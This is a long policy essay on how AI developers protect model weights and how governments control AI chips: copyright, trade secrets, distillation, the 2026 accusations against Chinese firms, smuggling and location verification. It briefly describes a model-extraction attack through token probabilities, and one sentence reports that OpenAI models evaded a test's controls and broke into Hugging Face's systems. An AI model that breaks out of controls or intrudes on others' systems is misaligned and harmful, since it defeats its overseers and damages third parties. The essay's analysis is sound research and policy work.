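Developers who train models on other people's work also have to stop competitors from copying those models. A leading model may cost more than $100 million to train, yet its weights fit on a portable drive. The law gives those weights less protection than it gives a newspaper article, so most developers keep them secret and sell the model's answers instead of copies of the weights. But a competitor can buy the answers and train its own model on them. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

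### Copyright and patents

Copyright may not cover a model's weights, because it protects what a person has expressed and no person writes the weights. Engineers choose the data and the design, then a program sets billions of numbers. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, gives another reason for doubt, which is that American copyright law excludes systems and methods of operation. In 1879, for example, the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about bookkeeping gave its author no rights over the bookkeeping method.

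Developers and photographers both make creative choices and let a machine do the rest, but a photographer can foresee roughly what the picture will look like, while no engineer can foresee a model's weights. This makes a developer's claim to copyright in the weights weaker than a photographer's claim to a picture. Meta relied on copyright in March 2023, when it asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a tool for downloading its leaked LLaMA model, but no court ruled on the claim. If a Munich court was right that a model can contain copies of song lyrics, songwriters may have a better copyright claim over part of a model than its developer has over any of it.

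Patents can cover a new training method, but they are poorly suited to weights because weights emerge gradually from training and change with each version. A patent also requires the inventor to publish how the invention works, which would help competitors abroad.

### Trade secrets and the xAI case

Trade-secret law suits weights better than copyright does. It protects information that is valuable because competitors lack it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, and it doesn't require a human author. But it forbids only improper ways of getting the secret, so a competitor that independently trains an equally good model owes nothing. Protection also ends once the information becomes generally known. A developer might win damages from a thief who posted its weights online, but it could not make them secret again.

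Even when an employee takes secrets, it can be hard to win a case against the company that might benefit. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession. It accused two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, xAI had described what the employees did but not what OpenAI did.

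The new complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed it for good on 15 June in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). She held that asking candidates about past work is routine and does not amount to asking for secrets. The first slide was labeled "confidential material", but xAI did not allege that Li showed that slide, and OpenAI's engineers could have thought the label referred to his confidentiality agreement with OpenAI.

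Lin added that merely hearing a secret would not have made OpenAI liable. To be liable under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company must actively acquire, disclose or use the secret. Stempel (2026), in *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI denied ever acquiring xAI's secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing.

If the case had continued, xAI might have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. A stolen training method leaves no obvious trace, unlike a stolen customer list, where the customers start getting calls from a competitor. Courts sometimes infer copying from how quickly a competitor develops a product. In 2019 a judge found it suspicious that a startup demonstrated advanced self-driving only ten weeks after an employee left its rival WeRide. The inference is weaker in AI, where several developers improve quickly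 at the same time.

Companies are suing anyway. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers attribute the trend to fierce competition for engineers and the lack of other intellectual property protection. A suit against a former employee can work faster than one against a competitor. xAI quickly obtained an order keeping Li out of OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. But that outcome weakened xAI's case against OpenAI, because Li never worked there, so he could not have used the files on OpenAI's behalf.

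### Terms of service

Developers fill some of these gaps by contract. Their terms usually give customers rights in the text of each answer and reserve everything else. They also forbid customers from reverse-engineering the model or training a competing one on its answers. *Shadow Derivatives* argues that such terms recreate an exclusive right that copyright law withholds by design, and that courts should therefore hesitate before enforcing them. Large business customers can often negotiate the price but rarely these restrictions.

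A contract binds only the people who agree to it. In February 2023 Meta began giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. About a week later somebody posted a download link on 4chan, and people who used it could get the weights without agreeing to the licence.

Resale causes a similar problem for models that developers keep on their own servers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers who illegally sell access to leading American models in China. Their customers may never see the developer's terms, and an American company would have to identify them before it could sue them. Closing the reseller's account is usually quicker, but the reseller can open another.

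### Guarding the files

Because the legal protections are weak, developers rely mainly on physical and computer security to keep others out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security, each defined by the strongest attack it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget for one operation |
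|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for a few days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group, or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, making the theft a top priority | Up to $1 billion |

Basic practices, such as strong passwords and prompt software updates, are enough for the lower levels. The middle levels require a developer to keep the weights on a few closely monitored machines and limit how many employees can access them. RAND's team judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that developers would need help from national security agencies to do so. Much of the burden of tighter security is lost time, because researchers work more slowly when they cannot freely copy a model and experiment on it.

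Developers can protect model weights fairly cheaply by limiting how fast data can leave the data center. A thief sending out 100 megabytes a second needs about half an hour to steal a 200-gigabyte model. At 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft takes 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit barely affects customers, since a page of text is only a few kilobytes. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025.

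Developers will still tend to buy too little security, because they don't bear all the harm from a theft. Suppose moving from level 3 to level 4 costs 50 a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by 4 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer 1,000, the upgrade saves it only 40 a year on average, so it has no financial reason to buy it. If the theft would also cost other people 1,000, the upgrade saves 80 a year in total, which is more than it costs.

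A developer may also need protection from its own models. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls on a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A model that can do this might also help an intruder copy weights from inside.

### How answers give a model away

In the classic form of distillation, the weaker model (the student) learns from the probability that the stronger one (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. If the teacher gives token *i* a probability of *p*<sub>i</sub> and the student gives it *q*<sub>i</sub>, training reduces

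L = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *q*<sub>i</sub>

which is smallest when the two models agree. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. L is then 0.55, and training can lower it to 0.33, at which point the student gives the same probabilities as the teacher.

Commercial services usually return only text, so a student model learns less from each answer. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that "distillation" now covers training on a stronger model's written answers, and even using the stronger model to grade a weaker model's attempts.

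When a service returns more than text, it can leak some of the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the token probabilities available to customers to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The method recovered only that layer, so a thief would still have needed to train the rest.

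Distillation can transfer a great deal of skill on particular tasks. DeepSeek showed this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by training a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that its own R1 model had worked through. The table compares the smaller model's scores with R1's, and with the scores of the same small model when it was trained by trial and error instead.

| Test | R1 | Small model, distilled | Small model, trial and error |
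|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 40.2% |

Distillation closed 78 per cent of the gap in mathematics between R1 and a smaller model trained by trial and error, and 66 per cent of the gap in programming. Conditions were favourable, because DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning and could discard examples with wrong answers.

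An earlier paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), reported less impressive results from training small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the models' outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models improved little or not at all on tasks that the training examples did not cover. They had copied ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Together, the two studies suggest that a distiller can copy a skill it targets with many good examples, but cannot cheaply copy all of the teacher model's knowledge.

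Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, fewer than many honest business customers would make. If each answer had 2,000 tokens and the price was $15 per million tokens, the three developers would have paid about $480,000 for the answers. That may cover the cost of running the model, but not the sales Anthropic later loses to a competing model distilled from those answers. Charging every customer enough to cover the lost sales would drive many of them away.

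It is less clear how much these exchanges helped. According to Sokhansanj, MiniMax made 13 million of them, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek only 150,000, yet DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected with its own model, so DeepSeek may have learned more from other sources. If it did not, it probably owes most of its success to its own research.

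### The accusation against six Chinese companies

The White House accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in April 2026. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the practice let foreign developers release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a more detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. To get round bans on Chinese users, the companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as transfer stations and switched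 to another route when a developer blocked them. The agencies also accused MiniMax of trying to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Either the dates are wrong or the agencies meant later campaigns and later versions of V3.

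The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' work, which is harder to accept than the claim that it took place. They say, for example, that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. Moonshot could have used the data to improve a nearly finished model in that time, but it could hardly have built one. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

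China had already rejected the accusation over Kimi K3 in July, when its Ministry of Commerce pointed to the short interval between Chinese and American releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry added that nearly 200 American startups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. After the September advisory, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own technological strength (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

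China's Ministry of Commerce gave a longer answer the same day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accused the United States of protecting a monopoly in computing power. It also objected to American companies' terms of service, especially the bans on users in certain countries, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

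Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", which supports the claim that distillation is common. The ministry also says that American developers distil Chinese models, but many of those models are open-weight, so developers can distil them without deceiving anyone. Neither point rebuts the allegation that Chinese companies used false accounts.

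### Klaassen's charge of inconsistency

A week before the advisory, the US Justice Department argued in court that training on copyrighted work is fair use. In *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, Klaassen (2026) argues that the US government is inconsistent when it defends American developers who train on the world's writing but condemns Chinese developers who train on American models' answers. In both cases, somebody paid to produce the material and a developer learned from it without permission. American developers buy data and sell models, so they gain from weak rights in data and strong rights in models.

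The best answer is that the Chinese companies did wrong in how they got the material. The agencies themselves call distillation a legitimate and useful technique. In August, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) had already objected to fraudulent access and not to distillation itself. On this view, a developer may learn from anything it obtains honestly. Judge Alsup ruled similarly in *Bartz* that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had to answer for downloading pirated ones.

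This answers Klaassen's charge only if Washington applies the same rule to data. Chinese developers used false accounts because American companies would have refused to serve them. Publishers also try to keep bots out, with login walls and instructions to crawlers, and some bots disguise themselves to get in. A government that objects to fraudulent access should therefore support a newspaper whose paywall an AI company has evaded. It need not support a blogger whose page was open to everyone, because the Justice Department's argument would still apply there.

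The appeals court ruled against Ross partly because the company had used a competitor's work to build a substitute. The agencies say the Chinese companies did the same, but the headnotes in *Ross* had human authors, and a model's answers may not. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody holds copyright in those answers. Current American copyright law treats it as learning, at least where no person contributed enough to an answer to count as its author.

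### What could stop distillation

The security agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could hurt many honest customers. Suppose 100 of a developer's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers. About 11 honest customers would then get worse answers for every distiller flagged, without knowing why. If the developer closed their accounts instead, they could at least see the mistake and contest it.

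Sharing information among companies would help because a distiller who spreads requests across several of them can look normal to each one. But competitors who cooperate risk breaking antitrust law, so Sokhansanj proposes a narrow exemption.

Existing law applies more readily to the deception a distiller uses to gain access than to the distillation itself. Sokhansanj considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, the most promising basis for a case. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, so breaking a website's terms is generally not a crime under it. But an appeals court has upheld convictions of people who used others' credentials to log in to a state website. A distiller that opens false accounts after a developer has cut off its access might be similarly liable.

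A trade-secret claim is weaker, because any customer can get a model's ordinary answers. In July Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers had obtained a model's hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. The September advisory lists extracting reasoning among distillers' methods. A trade-secret claim would become more plausible if the agencies can show that ordinary customers could not get this reasoning.

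In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions over distillation. In mid-November, Hansen was still calling for the bill to be passed and for the companies to be put on the Entity List, which covers foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American exports. Sanctions would punish a company after it had distilled a model, and would do little to stop one that was willing to bear them.

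Fedasiuk expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. Even a delay can be valuable to a developer. Suppose a model costs 100 to build and earns 10 a month until a competitor offers a good substitute. If the substitute takes twelve months to arrive, the developer earns 120 and makes a profit. If distillation cuts that to six months, the developer earns only 60 and would not have built the model. However, part of the developer's loss is a gain to users, who get a cheaper substitute.

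For this reason Sokhansanj opposes a new property right in outputs. Developers with such a right could stop others from learning from their work while still learning from everyone else's, which would entrench the few largest developers. Congress and the courts seem more likely to strengthen the rules on access. There is perhaps a four in five chance that no federal statute or appeals court will give developers a general right, by the end of 2028, to stop people who never agreed to their terms from training on a model's answers. That chance would fall if a bill defining distillation as trade-secret theft reached the floor of either chamber, or if government tests showed that distillation passes on dangerous abilities.

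### Why some developers give weights away

A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of the income from selling access, because other companies can run the model and compete on price. This can still pay if the developer earns its money elsewhere. Let *S* be the profit from selling access and *D* the profit that a free model brings to the developer's other business. It will publish the weights if

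*D* > *S*

Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) by writing that selling access to models was not Meta's business. A free model can also attract outside engineers who improve it, and stop a competitor from charging Meta for something it needs.

*S* is small for a model that trails the best ones, since few customers will pay much for it. Publishing the weights may be the best way to win users. This is especially true for Chinese developers, because a foreign company can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending confidential data to China. A developer may also publish a model that it has replaced, as xAI did with Grok 2.5 in August 2025, and that model may still be very useful to others.

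If this reasoning is right, developers will publish less as they approach the lead and *S* grows. A government may want them to publish more. China's commerce ministry, for example, says it encourages open source because open source spreads the benefits of AI. A company that relies on state support could therefore keep publishing even when doing so is no longer profitable.

### Export controls and the spread of Chinese models

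Governments can also restrict exports of weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

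China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model on machines abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or an API. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

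The draft protects a model's files more than its abilities, because a foreign competitor could still distil a restricted model through its website. It also gives the Chinese government a say over future open releases without ending them. If officials began to refuse licences for the strongest models, this would suggest they had come to value exclusive control more than having foreign users.

American companies already depend on openly released model weights. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, capable and easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the chairs' examples. The chairs called this a security risk and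 warned that replacing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The government can enforce such a ban on its contractors because it can inspect them and stop paying them. Enforcing one on everyone else would be much harder, since a company can run a downloaded model without contacting its developer. The chairs also recommended building up American open models, which would give companies an alternative. But the developers of those models would have to fund them without selling access, and could not withdraw them after release.

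## Which rights over compute the state keeps

An AI chip, unlike training data or a model's weights, has an undisputed owner. It is a rival good with a serial number, and the owner can lock it in a building. Governments and companies argue over which rights come with it. The US government decides whether the chip may cross certain borders and, since November 2026, whether its owner may rent large amounts of computing time to Chinese companies. European and some American state laws impose duties on those who use enough chips to train a very large model.

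### The right to export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of advanced chips. Its authority also covers chips made in Taiwan and bought by a Malaysian company, because the United States claims jurisdiction over many goods made abroad with American technology.

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send the best AI chips to China and intended to refuse most applications. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, designed slower versions that fell just outside the limits. BIS tightened the limits a year later to cover those chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a companion rule that extended controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration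 stopped its sale in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

The Biden administration had meanwhile tried to control exports to the whole world. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let close allies buy freely and shut out China. It capped most other countries at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips each through 2027, though some approved companies could exceed the cap. Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Chip companies and allied governments protested, and days before the deadline the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

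This left the law unclear for a year. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance saying that such purchases had required a licence since 2023. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using the chips they had, but did not define the term.

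Sales to China became easier for a time. From 15 January 2026, BIS considered applications to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 there case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers and independent testing in the United States. President Trump had announced the month before that the government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds, so it claimed part of the income as well as a say over who could buy the chips.

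### The right to rent out

A Chinese developer can train on chips without importing them by renting them in Singapore and sending its data over the internet. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

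"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. For AI chips this is roughly the number of trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s. Running all year at 40 per cent of full speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, they would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is enough to train a serious model, but a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take them ten years.

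The limit applies to each data centre, or to several that operate as one over a network. A Chinese company might therefore stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It could serve customers from those sites, but training a single model across them would be slow and awkward.

The restriction also applies to later owners of the chip. It covers a change in use after the original export, even if the chip's current holder took no part in that sale. This is similar to a covenant that "runs with the land" in land law, such as a ban on building a pub that binds every later buyer of a plot. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

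The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at an Illinois company whose vetted customers in Malaysia now face more checks.

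### The right to use

Owners keep nearly all of the right to use their chips. Three laws impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations, but none requires a permit to train.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model; reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; secure the model |
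| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; if annual revenue exceeds $500 million, also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Broadly similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident |

A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the American threshold, takes about 69 million chip-hours if the chips work at 40 per cent of full speed. That costs nearly $140 million at $2 an hour, so any company that crosses the threshold can afford to write a report. Crossing the European threshold costs about $14 million, and a developer that does so may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

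Compute is easier to measure than danger, but it is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a less accurate one as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today will take 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over three years, and the American laws will no longer cover its developer. Distillation can also give a small model some of a large one's abilities. Legislators can lower the thresholds, but each cut would extend the laws to smaller companies and universities.

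These duties to inform and to take care leave the owner free to decide what to train. The federal government requires less. President Biden ordered developers in 2023 to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How many chips get through

Export controls are property rules, since an exporter needs the government's consent, and their value depends on whether the government can stop people who export without it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China made or bought legally, which implies a legal supply of roughly 1.2 million. Smuggled chips would then be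 about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the range, a third at the median and more than half at the high end.

The upper end of the range depends on guesses about undetected smuggling, but even the lower end is large. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found smuggling routes still operating in September, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

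A simple calculation shows why the trade is hard to stop. Suppose a server costs 300 abroad and sells for 400 in China. If officials seize a fraction *p* of shipments, the smuggler makes money as long as

(1 − *p*) × 400 > 300

so they must seize more than a quarter to make smuggling unprofitable. If tighter controls push the Chinese price to 600, they must seize more than half. Prison sentences raise the smuggler's costs too, but mostly for people within reach of an American court.

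Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang blamed a long supply chain in which the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", and said Nvidia had obeyed the law. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) describes Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips. Nvidia tried to inspect the shipments, got the impression that Megaspeed did not want every box opened, and stopped selling to the company. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

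Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether it stays in Singapore or ends up in Shenzhen, while any harm to American security falls on others. Without outside pressure, it would therefore spend too little on tracking its customers, just as a developer spends too little on guarding its weights. A threat to its licences or reputation gives it a reason to track them more closely, and it has recently begun to do so.

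### Chips that report where they are

Physical inspection is slow, so lawmakers want chips to prove their location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

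300 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres

Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within 3 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 450 kilometres. A smuggler cannot speed up the signal, so it is hard to pass off a chip in China as one in Singapore unless somebody copies the chip's cryptographic key.

Nvidia could add location verification through a software update, and fewer than 500 servers would provide accurate coverage worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called a proposed requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia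 Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

On 30 November Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies (neoclouds) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks chips' location and identity. It did not say when the requirement would start. The software covers just over 100,000 chips so far, less than a sixth of Epoch's median estimate for the number of chips smuggled. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

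A location check accurate to twenty miles can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which customer is using it. Such checks therefore help to enforce limits on exports much more than limits on renting. They also don't work on a chip that is switched off, because it cannot reply. Huang told senators that computers often sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up, which gives a smuggler time and an excuse when a chip doesn't reply.

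The think tank CNAS (2025) also recommended a more modest measure, under which companies would notify BIS of every chip export and change of ownership. Like a land registry, this would show who last held a missing chip, though it would not stop a determined smuggler.

### The pending defence bill

Congress is about to decide how much of this becomes law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

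- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules.

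Much would depend on how the Commerce Department applied the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. That bill gave the department up to a year to impose a security mechanism, and "periodic" audits would meet the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. The objection is sound, but electronic checks at random times would largely answer it.

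### How lawful buyers get chips

Within these limits, companies allocate compute by contract, and most large buyers commit for years. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, reported in its 2025 prospectus that committed contracts brought in 96 per cent of its 2024 revenue. Such contracts are usually take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. Lenders insist on this because idle chips earn nothing and newer chips may soon lower the rental price.

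Long contracts can leave chips idle. Suppose a startup has signed for 1,000 chips at $3 an hour each and now needs only 700, while another company would pay $2 an hour each for the rest. Reselling them would recover $600 an hour, or about $5.3 million a year, but if the contract forbids resale, the 300 chips may sit idle. Some marketplaces, such as SF Compute, let customers sell back hours they do not need. Resale is efficient, but each resale lengthens the chain of customers' customers that Huang described and makes it harder to know who is training what.

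Nvidia also rations its chips. When demand exceeded supply in early 2024, Huang told investors that the company tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid shipping them to customers whose data centres were not ready. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, later described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Huang for more. If Nvidia had instead raised its price until demand matched supply, the highest bidders would probably have been the few giant cloud companies that are also designing their own chips, so it had reason to keep smaller buyers in business. In 2025 it went further and agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave failed to sell, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. A buyer's access to compute depends partly on one company's strategy, which no public rule governs.

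An open market in computing time is beginning to form. In May 2025 the company Silicon Data launched a daily index of H100 rental prices, and several firms have since announced futures or swaps that settle against such indices. Suppose an operator expects to rent out chips next year and can sell a futures contract at $2.40 an hour. If the index falls to $1.80, the operator rents out its chips at $1.80 and collects $0.60 from the contract. If the index rises to $3, the operator rents them out at $3 and pays $0.60 on the contract. Either way the operator gets $2.40 an hour, and a lender may accept that fixed income in place of a long contract with a single customer.

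Such contracts transfer money but no computing time, so they pose no problem for export controls. Their weakness is that chip-hours vary in value. A thousand well-connected chips for a month are worth more than the same number of hours scattered over many sites, and an index that mixes the two may not protect anyone well. Traders also can't store cheap hours to sell when the price rises, which will tend to make prices volatile, as in electricity markets.

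### A place in the queue for electricity

A data centre also needs permission to draw power. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt connection supports about 70,000 of them. Utilities grant these connections under rules that regulators approve, and in many places a connection has become harder to get than the chips.

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (April 2025) that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and projected use of about 945 in 2030.

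Many plans for new data centres are speculative. The projection for 2030 equals an average of about 108 gigawatts worldwide, but by the end of 2025 companies had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of data centres and other large users in Texas alone. Under a first-come rule, an application costs little compared with the value of the connection it might secure. If it costs $100,000 and has a one-in-twenty chance of securing a connection worth $10 million, it is worth $500,000 on average. A company planning one data centre will therefore apply in several places, and the utility cannot tell which site the company intends to use.

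This repeats the race to claim land, and the remedy is to make idle claims expensive. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff for the utility AEP Ohio that makes new data centres pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. A Texas law of the same year requires users of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for a study, show that they control the site, and disclose any duplicate requests in the state. New users of that size must also let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency.

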